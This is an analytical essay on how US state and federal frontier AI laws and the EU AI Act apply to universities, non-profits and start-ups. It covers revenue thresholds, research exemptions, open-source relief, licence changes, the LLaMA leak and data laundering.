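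Affiliates are organisations under common control. A university with $400 million of its own revenue would exceed the threshold if it controlled a hospital with another $200 million. A campus of a state university system would probably have to count the whole system's revenue, because one board controls all of it.

Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up with no sales can train one frontier model after another and stay below the threshold. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A non-profit might exceed the threshold through donations, because American accounting rules treat most of them as revenue. A $600 million gift for a training run could make a non-profit institute a large frontier developer for the following year.

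New York's 2025 test avoided this difference because it was based on what a developer spent on computing. Morrison Foerster says the change to a revenue test narrows the group with the heavier duties. The change also affects which developers are in that group. A start-up with no revenue and a $170 million training run would have been a large developer under the 2025 bill but will not be one in 2027.

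### The FRONTIER Act's double test

The federal bill defines a large developer as one that had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the preceding 36 months. The revenue requirement therefore averages less than $17 million a year. The bill also defines a tier of "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. Developers must apply the tests again on the first day of each month, so their status can change monthly.

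Any big university would pass the revenue test, so its status would depend on spending. The U.S. House of Representatives' text counts costs paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating any AI, not only frontier models. The university would have to add up this spending across all its departments. If it came to $100 million a year, or $300 million over three years, the university could add four training runs of $170 million each, for a total of $980 million. A fifth run would make it a large developer. Free computing time might not count, because the university would not have paid for it. Access to a public computing cluster could therefore keep a university in the lowest tier for longer.

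A start-up also has to meet both conditions to leave the lowest tier. One with no revenue could spend $5 billion on AI and stay there, because its sales have not passed $50 million. The bill's thresholds are meant to identify developers that present catastrophic risk, and a spending test alone would do this better, because developers spend the money to build a model before they earn revenue from it.

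The federal bill's definition of "affiliate" may contain a drafting error. The state laws include organisations that control each other directly or through intermediaries. The federal bill mentions only control through an intermediary, so a company could argue that a subsidiary it owns directly is not an affiliate and that their figures should not be added together.

### What developers below the thresholds still owe

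In all three states, a frontier developer that is not large still owes the basic transparency report, incident reports and truthful statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid developers of any size from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's act has no such protection. In Illinois the developer must also tell these employees about their rights, by a notice in the workplace or in writing once a year. At a university, these protections might cover only the handful of staff responsible for the model's safety.

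Illinois has no academic exemption, but the word "researching" in its law helps researchers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, giving someone access to a model mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" it does not count as deployment. The California and New York laws mention only developing and evaluating. A university that lent its model to outside groups studying how it works internally would not have deployed it in Illinois. In California or New York, the university would have to argue that these groups were evaluating the model. Even in Illinois, the research has to be about the model, so lending it to historians for help with their archives would probably count as deployment.

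The states have little means of enforcing these lighter duties. The main penalties in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers. A small institute that failed to report an incident would break the law, but neither act sets a fine for it. The states' attorneys general might still have powers under other laws, and few universities would want to be known for hiding an accident, but a less scrupulous developer might ignore the duty.

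The FRONTIER Act would be much stricter with small developers. Its penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to every frontier developer, and each day counts as a separate violation. An institute that reported a theft of its model weights ten days late could owe up to $10 million. Breaking an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill also requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report that includes the risk assessments made under its safety framework, but only large developers need a framework, so the others would presumably leave that part blank.

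### What large developers owe in addition

Besides producing a safety framework and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, large developers must register with the government in New York and Illinois, and would have to do so under the FRONTIER Act. They file a disclosure statement with their addresses, contacts and, for companies, principal owners. They renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. A university has no shareholders, so most of the ownership questions would not apply to it.

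Registration also costs money. Both states charge each large developer a proportional share of the cost of administering the law, but neither specifies what the share is proportional to. If the shares were equal, a university with one research model would pay as much as Google.

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and registration starts the same day. The duties to have a framework and a yearly audit begin on 1 January 2028.

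### Is a public university a "person"?

In all three states, a frontier developer has to be a "person". New York and Illinois define the word much as SB 1047 did, so a state university could again argue that it is a governmental body and has no duties under the law. The phrase "any other nongovernmental organization" supports this argument, because "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too. This accidental exemption would be wider than the one New York wrote deliberately, because it would apply even if the university sold its model.

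As with SB 1047, the argument might fail for a university whose governing board is legally a corporation. Neither act is in force yet, so no court has had to decide the question.

The question matters most in Illinois, where a public university has no academic exemption. The state's general rules for interpreting statutes allow "person" to include public bodies, but a specific definition usually overrides a general rule. In New York, the question mainly affects public universities from other states, and New York's own public universities when they do something other than research on AI models.

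The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), where it held that public school districts were not "persons" subject to suit under the California False Claims Act. It reasoned in part that large damages could harm the districts' ability to educate children. A duty to publish a short report is a much smaller burden, so the University of California could not count on the same result.

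The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this by applying to any "entity" operating in interstate or foreign commerce. A state university is an entity in the ordinary sense. It could argue that a model it used only in its own laboratories was not "used in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill's definition of a foundation model requires. This argument is the closest the bill comes to an exemption for non-commercial work, but it is weak because American courts interpret interstate commerce broadly and university research involves grants, staff and equipment from all over the country.

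### Four developers compared

Suppose four developers each train one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $170 million, and publish the weights:

- a private university with $6 billion in yearly revenue, mostly from its hospitals
- a public university with $3 billion in yearly revenue
- a non-profit institute that normally takes in $40 million a year, and received a gift of $200 million to pay for the training
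- a start-up with no revenue that has raised $2 billion from investors and spent $1.5 billion of it on AI

In the table, "basic" means the duties of developers below the thresholds, and "full" means those duties plus the ones for large developers. The New York column is based on the assumption that publishing the weights counts as academic research.

| Developer | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act bill |
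|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private university | Full | None if in New York; full if elsewhere | Full | Basic |
| Public university | Full, if a "person" | None if in New York; full if elsewhere and a "person" | Full, if a "person" | Basic |
| Non-profit institute | Basic | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| Start-up | Basic | Basic | Basic | Basic |

In California and Illinois, the private university has heavier duties than the start-up, although the start-up has spent far more on AI and probably intends to sell what it makes. The university counts as "large" because of its hospitals' revenue. Lawmakers chose a revenue test to protect small businesses, and they may not have considered its effect on a rich university. Such a university can afford to write a safety framework, but so can a start-up with $2 billion from investors, which does not have to write one.

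New York's 2025 bill would have had nearly the opposite result. It would have exempted both universities for research, wherever they were, and treated the institute and the start-up as large developers because each had spent more than $100 million on computing.

Under the FRONTIER Act, all four have the same duties, but for different reasons. The universities and the institute have enough revenue to count as large but have not spent $1 billion on AI. The start-up has spent enough but has no revenue. The institute would see the biggest practical change, because a late incident report that carries no fine under New York's or Illinois's act could cost it millions under the federal act.

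The FRONTIER Act would also affect New York's academic exemption because, according to Rep. Trahan's office, it is meant to displace state laws including the RAISE Act. New York's exemption applies only to New York's own article, so it would not protect a university from the federal duties that replaced that article. A New York university whose research was exempt under state law would have to report incidents to the Commerce Department and, if it released its model, publish a transparency report.

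## Exemptions for scientific research in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts work done purely for science, whoever does it, and development work of any kind until someone supplies or uses the result. A company's laboratory can therefore qualify. Universities have no exemption of their own, so a university can fail to qualify if its work has another purpose or if it gives its model to other people.

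Most of the Act's exemptions for research are in two clauses of Article 2, which defines the Act's scope. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose ...", along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also contains an exception for research. Lawyers disagree about how these provisions interact, especially about whether a university loses its exemption when it posts a model's weights online with a paper.

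### What starts the duties

The Act borrows its structure from EU product-safety law, so the duties of a provider (the developer of a model or system) begin when the product is placed on the market or put into service. Placing on the market means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, either to somebody else or for the developer's "own use" in the EU, so a system that is only used inside the developer's organisation can still count.

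Under the Act, an AI system is a model combined with other components, such as a user interface. Placing a system on the market or putting it into service starts the duties that apply to it. For a general-purpose model on its own, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market, so a university that experiments on a model's weights alone is in a safer position than one that builds a chatbot on them. Wernick and Meding (2026) point out in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that even a demonstration on a project's website can count as a system.

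Under Article 3(10), a developer makes a model available on the market by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anybody pays, and a free download can therefore meet this definition. The developer's location doesn't matter, so a university in Boston that offers its model to users in Europe is in the same position as one in Paris.

The Act does not define "commercial activity". The European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, explains it as supply in a business-related context. Authorities judge this case by case from the regularity of the supply, the nature of the product and the supplier's intentions. Non-profit bodies can engage in commercial activity, but occasional supply by charities or hobbyists does not count. A doctoral student who uploads one model with a thesis would have a good argument that this is not commercial, and a much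 stronger one than an institute that releases an improved version every few months and helps companies use it.

Wernick and Meding think that "commercial" should cover professional activity in general, including a university's. They argue that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, that public authorities can be providers, and that excluding public bodies would defeat the law's purpose. The last argument is weaker than it looks, because a public authority that builds a system for its own use puts it into service, and the Act does not require putting into service to be commercial. The Act can therefore apply to governments without treating all professional work as commerce.

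### The meaning of "sole purpose"

In *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) apply Article 2(6) to medical examples. A university that builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only for laboratory research is exempt, but a hospital research unit that builds a similar system and uses it in routine care is not. They also think the exemption does not apply when a university buys a company's diagnostic tool and uses it only for research, because the company did not develop the tool solely for science.

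The Act's preamble supports the view that the Act still applies to AI tools that researchers buy. According to Recital 25, as published by the AI Act Explorer, any system that people may use for research, other than one specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, "should remain subject to the provisions of this Regulation". Recitals are not binding, but they help courts interpret the articles.

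The exemption is harder to apply when developers change a system's purpose. For example, developers might start building a system to detect melanoma in patients, then decide to finish it purely as a research tool and use it only for research. Read literally, the exemption would not cover this system, because science was not its sole purpose throughout development. Meszaros and colleagues consider the position unclear, because it would make little sense to regulate this system and exempt an identical one that was always intended for research. They also ask whether a model that began as pure research would lose its exemption retroactively if it later proved commercially valuable.

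The "sole purpose" test concerns the developer's purpose, not the model's abilities, so a general-purpose model could meet it despite having many uses. For example, a university could train a very large model only to find out how such models learn. Its grant application and access records would be useful evidence of that purpose, and a plan to found a company on the results would be evidence against it.

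Wernick and Meding doubt that Article 2(6) covers general-purpose models, because it refers only to "AI models" and the Act has separate exceptions for general-purpose ones. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, applies Article 2(6) to them. His reading seems better because general-purpose models are the only models that the Act regulates in their own right. If Article 2(6) did not cover them, the words "or AI models" would have almost no effect.

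### What counts as scientific

The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, and Kostov (2026) finds the same distinction in the Act's phrase "sole purpose". Kostov thinks that, as a result, even a complete exclusion of scientific research can seem too narrow to protect scientific freedom.

Pistillo looks for a definition in the EU's rules on chemicals, which separate the two kinds of research by scale and by purpose. Scientific research, on this model, happens under controlled conditions at laboratory scale and does not aim at a product. He suggests these examples for AI:

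- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study it
- models that researchers train in order to work out how a network performs its computations
- a model that Google DeepMind built with a medical institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies

Finding ways to get more computation from training chips would be product-oriented, and so would developing a training method that fixes weaknesses in a company's current systems.

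The scale test could exclude the models this debate is about. A training run that occupies 20,000 chips for months is not laboratory scale in any ordinary sense, even if a university does it purely to learn something. Pistillo acknowledges this difficulty, citing the Large Hadron Collider as an example of pure science on an enormous scale. Purpose is the better guide because the AI Act does not mention scale.

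Purpose can also be difficult to establish. A company's researchers might publish a new learning method for neural networks as science, and the company might then build its next product on it. EU data-protection law defines scientific research more broadly than the chemicals rules do. Its preamble includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. If the Commission or a court adopted that definition, corporate laboratories would qualify for Article 2(6) much more easily.

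Michèle Finck, a law professor at the University of Tübingen, also draws the comparison with data protection. According to the university's summary of her 2025 article on the Act's "lost research exemption", she concludes that the exemptions are ambiguous and hard to apply, and may not give researchers the safe space that legislators intended. She asks for clearer guidance on how to interpret them.

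### Work before a model is used or released

Article 2(8) does not require a scientific purpose, so a company that intends from the start to sell its model is exempt while it plans, trains and refines it. In *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, lists experimentation, pre-training and post-training among the activities that do not by themselves make the Act apply. Pistillo's chapter is a later, fuller version of this analysis.

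Recital 25 shows how Articles 2(8) and 2(6) work together. Article 2(8) exempts the development of an AI system or model until the developer puts it into service or on the market. Article 2(6) can then exempt the finished system or model, but only if its sole purpose is science. For example, if a university trains a model to search for new catalysts, Article 2(8) covers the training. Once the university's chemists start to use the model, the exemption depends on Article 2(6), which should apply as long as they use it only for science. Article 2(6) is broader than New York's exemption, which requires the research to be about AI models.

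The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, even if the system is unfinished. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, can run these tests only under a testing plan with safeguards or in a "regulatory sandbox", a programme supervised by authorities.

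Meszaros and colleagues describe a borderline case in which a diagnostic system records conversations between doctors and patients in a hospital room and sends them to a laboratory, where researchers check its predictions. No doctor sees the output. Meszaros and colleagues think this may still be real-world testing, because the system is performing its intended task. If the researchers were only checking the microphones or the data connection, the work would probably still count as development. The distinction is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose.

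An exempt developer may still need to prepare for duties that arise later. A university that kept poor training records because it expected to remain exempt would struggle to produce the technical documentation or the public summary if it later decided to release the model. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether a trained model must be checked for compliance back to its origin, which they think would be impossible in practice. Keeping good records from the first day of training would remove most of the difficulty with modest effort.

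### The separate rules for general-purpose models

The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains the exclusion mentioned earlier for research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market. The exclusion overlaps with Article 2(8), but it covers research that uses a model as well as research on the model itself.

Recital 97 describes the same exception more narrowly, as applying to models used "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". The article does not include the word "sole". Wernick and Meding ask how prototyping, which normally leads to a product, can be part of a purpose that is solely research. The phrase makes more sense if "sole" only rules out other uses, such as serving customers, and does not require the research to be scientific.

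They also read this sentence of the recital as a special exception for models with systemic risk (broadly, those above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations). Pistillo reads it as applying to general-purpose models of every size. The wording favours Pistillo's reading, because the sentence begins with "The definition" and Article 3(63) defines all general-purpose models together.

Recital 109 looks like the most generous provision for scientists. Under it, people who "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research need not comply, but are encouraged to do so voluntarily. A researcher relying on it would not need to show that the model was both developed and used for science. Pistillo objects that EU courts do not allow a recital to override an article, so the stricter wording of Article 2(6) should prevail. Wernick and Meding cite the recital as confirmation that scientists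 are exempt from the duties, but do not think it protects them once they publish. A university would take a risk by relying on Recital 109 alone, though the recital could help a court choose between two plausible readings of an article.

### Weights posted with a conference paper

Machine learning researchers often publish a model's weights with the paper that describes it. Wernick and Meding argue that this can end the exemption. Article 2(6) mentions putting a model into service, but not placing it on the market. Anyone in the EU can download weights uploaded to a public site such as Hugging Face. If the upload is part of a commercial activity, it places the model on the market, so Article 2(8) no longer applies and the researchers have a provider's duties.

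One could reply that publication is itself part of research. Wernick and Meding cite the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of research as systematic investigation, and suggest that researchers can complete an investigation without uploading anything. Many scientists would disagree, because others cannot fully check a result without the model. The Act's wording supports Wernick and Meding more strongly than the dictionary does. Article 2(8) names both placing on the market and putting into service, but Article 2(6) names only putting into service, and the omission looks deliberate.

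Meszaros and colleagues read the same clause differently. They write that a system is exempt if it is developed and put into service "or placed on the market solely for research". On this view, a university could offer a model to other scientists without losing the exemption. But they do not explain why the clause should cover placing a system on the market, which it does not mention.

An unrestricted upload might not qualify for the exemption even on their reading, because anyone can download the model for any purpose. In a paper that Pistillo cites, Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued about an early draft of the Act that a public release probably does not have research as its sole purpose. The university's best argument may then be that a single academic upload is not a commercial activity. It could also appeal to the freedom of science in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wernick and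 Meding reply that the exemptions are how the Act protects that freedom, and that the exemptions do not cover publication.

The consequences of losing the exemption depend on the model's size and licence. A provider of a general-purpose model qualifies for the open-source relief if it releases the model under a free licence that lets others use, modify and share it, and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Such a provider is exempt from the two documentation duties, one owed to the authorities and the other to companies that build on the model. A qualifying university outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. None of this relief applies to models with systemic risk.

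| Published model | Duties if publication counts as placing on the market |
|---|---|
| No systemic risk, open-source licence | Copyright policy and training summary |
| No systemic risk, research-only licence | The same, plus both kinds of documentation |
| Systemic risk, any licence | All of these, plus risk assessment, incident reports and security |

Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers could reduce their exposure under the Act by publishing only a model's weights and not a working system. This may help with high-risk uses, which the Act regulates as systems, but not with general-purpose models, which it regulates directly. They also suggest stating that a model is intended only for science, or writing that limit into the licence, but it is uncertain whether such a limit would protect researchers.

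According to Wernick and Meding, a research-only licence would also keep a model from counting as open source under the guidelines on general-purpose models that the Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines do allow licence terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

For a model without systemic risk, a university therefore has to choose between an open-source licence and a research-only one. An open-source licence weakens the case for exemption but leaves a short and predictable list of duties, which makes it the safer choice for most institutions. A research-only licence might preserve the exemption and remove every duty, but if the exemption did not apply, the university would have to meet those duties and provide the documentation as well. Open-source relief is unavailable for a model with systemic risk, so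 a research-only licence would not forfeit any relief and might strengthen the university's case for exemption.

Wernick and Meding are right that a researcher could become a provider without realising it, but they overstate how much this threatens publication. They conclude that conference participants "are required to publish" their models, although they say earlier that the major conferences encourage it. They also warn that researchers would face the same requirements as Google or Meta. This is true of a university that publishes a model with systemic risk, but the duties for a smaller open-source model are much lighter.

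### A university project with a company partner

Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, criticised the exemption before the Act was final. In a seminar abstract included in Aalborg University's notice *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), she argued that the proposal failed to acknowledge how complex research had become, with many disciplines and a mix of public and private bodies. She was also concerned that companies might use the exemption to avoid their duties. Finck's main concern, by contrast, is that genuine researchers cannot tell whether they are covered.

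A company's involvement does not automatically disqualify a project from the exemption. Meszaros and colleagues consider that the exemption depends on whether the activity is exclusively scientific, and that whether the organisation is public or private is only an indication. Wernick and Meding accept that a research partner can use an exempt system directly. They also report that some commentators would, in certain circumstances, extend the exemption to corporate research units such as Google Health.

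A university and a drug company might train a general-purpose model together, the university to study how the model reasons about chemistry and the company to find compounds it can sell. Article 2(8) exempts both partners during development. Once they begin to use the model, Article 2(6) probably exempts neither of them, because they developed it partly for commercial purposes. The university's use may be purely scientific, but the exemption also depends on why the partners made the model.

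The partners could reduce this problem by separating their work. If the university trains a model alone for its own study and publishes the findings, the company can use them to train a different model. The university's model could keep its exemption, and the company would be responsible for the model it trains. This would be wasteful for a frontier model, where a second training run might cost more than $100 million.

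Sharing the finished model is cheaper but legally riskier. If the university licenses it to the company for business use, the university may have placed it on the market and become its provider. Meszaros and colleagues note that public funders often require researchers to transfer their results to industry, and some insist on a company partner before anyone knows whether the work has a practical use. Meeting the terms of a grant could therefore end a university's exemption. Meszaros and colleagues see a similar difficulty for free models that scientists offer to governments or charities, for example to predict disease or respond to disasters.

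Bizzaro and Napolitano blame the Act's reliance on an outdated division between commercial and non-commercial research. This criticism of Article 2(6) is fair for joint projects like this one. It applies much less to Article 2(8), which was written to protect commercial development too, so a mixed partnership is clearly exempt until the model goes into use.

### A company's model used only by its own researchers

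AI companies often use their newest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Apollo Research argues that the Act applies to this internal use unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research. Pistillo makes the argument in detail but accepts that the question is still open.

The argument is simplest for AI systems. A company that builds an AI coding assistant and gives it to its staff in Europe has supplied a system for its own use in the EU, which is part of the definition of "putting into service". The definition does not require an outside customer.

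For general-purpose models, the argument needs more steps:

1. The duties for such a model begin only when its provider places it on the market.
2. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and then puts the system into service, should count as having placed the model on the market.
3. Companies usually have to build a model into a system before staff can make much use of it, because it needs an interface, tools and access to data.
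4. Most internal use of a general-purpose model therefore places it on the market, even though no outsider can use it.

Pistillo adds that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market. But he is uneasy about reading the phrase this broadly, since "placing on the market" ordinarily suggests supplying someone else.

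The same recital contains an exception that weakens the argument for smaller models. The duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. This would help many universities, since a physics department that used its own model to analyse experimental data, for example, would probably meet both conditions even if it could not prove a sole scientific purpose. Under the recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the leading companies could not easily rely on the exception.

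Pistillo argues that Article 2(8), which exempts research and development, covers work on a model before its deployment but not work that people do with it afterwards, even if a company considers that later work research and development. If engineers use a finished but unreleased model to design its successor, their work on the successor is exempt, but the older model is already in service and the company needs another exemption for it. Article 2(6) would rarely help, because designing a successor to sell is product-oriented research.

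Wernick and Meding's reading is slightly more favourable to companies. They agree that "putting into service" includes in-house use, but say Article 2(8) seems to protect commercial providers' internal research and development. They do not discuss Apollo Research's main concern, an unreleased model that helps to build the next one.

The company's better argument comes from Article 3(63), whose exception covers models used for research or development before they are placed on the market. An unreleased model that helps engineers design its successor closely fits that wording. Pistillo can reply that, under Recital 97, the company placed the model on the market when it built it into an internal system. But he would then be using a recital to narrow an exception in a binding article, after objecting to using Recital 109 to widen one. He could answer that Recital 97 only explains what "placing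 on the market" means. A court might still find that the recital extends the phrase beyond its definition, which requires supply in the EU market.

His reading has the practical advantage of avoiding an odd result, in which the Act regulates a modest internal system, such as one for sorting job applications, but not a far more capable model that a company uses throughout its business. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have also agreed to assess systemic risks over a model's entire life, including development, so they cannot leave all of the assessment until release if the Act covers the model.

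### Guidance and the 2025 proposal to amend the Act

The Commission has said on its web page about AI research that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system is marketed or put into operation. Wernick and Meding quote this statement as an example of official confidence that they do not share. It accurately summarizes Article 2(8), but it does not help a scientist who wants to know whether an upload counts as marketing.

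In late 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify how the Act works in practice, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In the proposal, it recognised a need for guidelines on applying Articles 2(6) and 2(8). According to Wernick and Meding, the need was urgent because of research in medical AI, so the guidelines might concentrate on hospitals and patients and contain little about the weights of large language models.

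Wernick and Meding want the EU to settle when academic publication triggers a provider's duties and whether a research-only licence is effective, either by revising the Act or by issuing an authoritative interpretation. They would give researchers who have to comply the same concessions that the Act gives to small companies, but would not extend this relief to commercial developers that present their work as research.

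## What "non-commercial" means, and how research models become products

The EU's research exemption depends on a model's purpose, which outsiders can struggle to verify. People use "non-commercial" in at least five senses, and a model may fit one but not the others, so exempting any "non-commercial" model is less simple than it sounds.

### Five meanings

- The developer is a non-profit. Non-profits can still sell what they make. The Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits, a German research institute, earned royalties on its mp3 patents until 2017, as Parolini notes in *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025). If an institute like this trained a model on its own data and sold access to businesses, nothing but the developer would be non-commercial.
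- The licence forbids commercial use. A company could charge universities a yearly fee for a model and forbid them to use it in business.
- The training data is for non-commercial use only. A company could train a voice model on recordings licensed for research, then sell the model to call centres. It might be breaking the terms on the recordings, but the model would be an ordinary product.
- Access is free. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral 7B in 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use the model in a business.
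- Nobody outside has access. Bloomberg, which sells financial data, announced a model called BloombergGPT in 2023 and did not release it. The company built it to improve the products it sells.

Models that are free to access usually also allow commercial use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 top open-weight models and found that 61.4 per cent had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0.

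Different parts of one release can have different terms. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes Kurdish speech models whose developers started from F5-TTS, an existing speech system. The F5-TTS code has the permissive MIT licence, but the weights are restricted to non-commercial use, and the permissions for the audiobooks used in training rule out derivative works. The developers mentioned neither limit in the documentation for the models or the data.

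A non-commercial licence also binds only the people who receive the model. The owner can still sell the same weights to others, and some companies offer a free research licence alongside a paid commercial one. If a law exempted every model with a non-commercial licence, a company could qualify by publishing its model under one, while still selling access to it.

None of the laws and bills discussed so far bases an exemption on a model's licence or training data. New York's university clause depends partly on the type of developer, and the American definitions of deployment depend on whether outsiders have access to the model. The EU's test of "commercial activity" doesn't exactly match any of the five meanings, because supplying a model for free can still be commercial.

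### OpenAI's change of status

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the organisation started as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to expand its research. On 28 October 2025 it announced that the subsidiary had become a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent. The Foundation appoints the company's whole board. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing, as Wehner reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026).

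OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* still describes the organisation as a non-profit. This is true of the Foundation, but the Foundation controls one of the largest AI businesses in the world. A law that exempted non-profit developers would have to specify whether a business controlled by a non-profit qualifies. This question doesn't arise under the state revenue tests because they combine the revenue of organisations under common control.

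Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over its move away from its original structure. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose. For an exemption, a developer's status needs checking each time it trains or releases a model, because the organisation may have changed completely since its founding.

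### Changes of licence

A developer can open a research-only model to commercial use by changing its licence. Microsoft released Phi-2, a small language model, for research only in December 2023 and switched it to the MIT licence the following month. The weights were identical, so the model had the same capabilities, including any dangerous ones, under both licences.

Other people often remove the restrictions without asking the owner. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces licences from data sets to models and then to software. It covers about 365,000 data sets and 1.6 million models, and links the more popular models to 136,000 software projects. Only 20.7 per cent of the links from a non-commercial data set led to a model with a non-commercial licence, and 6.7 per cent of the links from a non-commercial model led to software with one. If the two steps were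 independent, about 1.4 per cent of such chains would keep the restriction to the end.

The audit's figures are better evidence that research-only warnings get lost than that nearly everyone breaks the law. A business that finds the software at the end of the chain will often see no sign that part of it was for research only. The figures don't show widespread lawbreaking, because it is unsettled whether the licence on a data set binds a model trained on it. The licence on a software project also covers the programmer's own code, which the programmer can often publish under a permissive licence even though it loads a restricted model.

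*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar pattern among models fine-tuned from other models. The licence changed in about 15 per cent of 320,065 cases, usually to a more permissive one. Some developers replaced a non-commercial licence with the MIT licence, which expressly allows sale. Fine-tuned models' descriptions were also, on average, about half as long as the originals'.

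### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to request access and accept a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a week later somebody posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users copied the models to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

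After the leak, people still worked with the models openly. Mondaq's *Llama Drama* describes how they got the largest one, with 65 billion weights, to run on a single Nvidia A100 chip, and a smaller one to run on a MacBook. The licence had not changed, so the models were still legally non-commercial. But Meta could enforce the licence only against people it could identify, and it no longer controlled who had access.

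The frontier laws would not have applied to LLaMA. Meta trained the largest model, which has 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/180 of the American threshold.

If a frontier model leaked in the same way, New York's current text would probably not require a transparency report, because a developer whose model is stolen has not made it available to anyone. The theft would be a reportable incident only if it led to death or injury. The New York State Senate's 2025 bill was stricter, counting theft or accidental release of the weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Neither version would have required a report from a university acting within its research exemption.

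A leak also gives the developer no chance to comply with duties that start on release. A company that plans to sell a research model can test it first, but a developer whose weights are stolen can rely only on the testing and security it already had.

### Outputs and donated computing

A company can use a research model without having its weights. It can put a large number of questions to the model and train its own model on the answers, which is a form of distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to generate 52,000 examples with one of OpenAI's commercial models and fine-tune the smallest LLaMA model on them. Their model, Alpaca, was an academic model trained on a company's outputs, but a company could use the same method with a university's model. A licence may forbid this, though a breach is difficult to prove if the company does not publish its training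 data.

Companies can also support research at the start and sell products based on it later. Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and the company Runway built the image generator Stable Diffusion, though it is usually associated with another company, Stability AI. They used computing that Stability AI had donated, as *Data Laundering* points out, and Stability AI then worked to make money from the model. The university had published the weights under a licence that allowed commercial use, so it did not have to sell the model or found a company for Stability AI to do this.

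### Data laundering

In 2022, the technology writer Andy Baio described "data laundering", using Stable Diffusion as one of his examples. *AI Data Laundering* quotes his definition, an "academic-to-commercial pipeline" in which researchers gather large amounts of material that companies end up using. Baio argued that outsourcing this work lets companies avoid accountability and possibly legal liability. As quoted in Nieman Lab's *AI data laundering* (2022), he thought copyright infringement would be harder to prove if the collection and training had taken place in a non-commercial setting.

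Another example is Meta's video generator Make-A-Video. Meta trained it partly on about 10 million preview clips from the stock-footage company Shutterstock, as Willison showed in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos* (2022). University researchers had collected the clips for academic work.

The German non-profit LAION published the image data set LAION-5B, part of which the Munich researchers used. LAION's website advised against using the data set for "ready-to-go industrial products", according to Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way*, but the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney trained on it. A company that ignored this advice did not necessarily break any licence.

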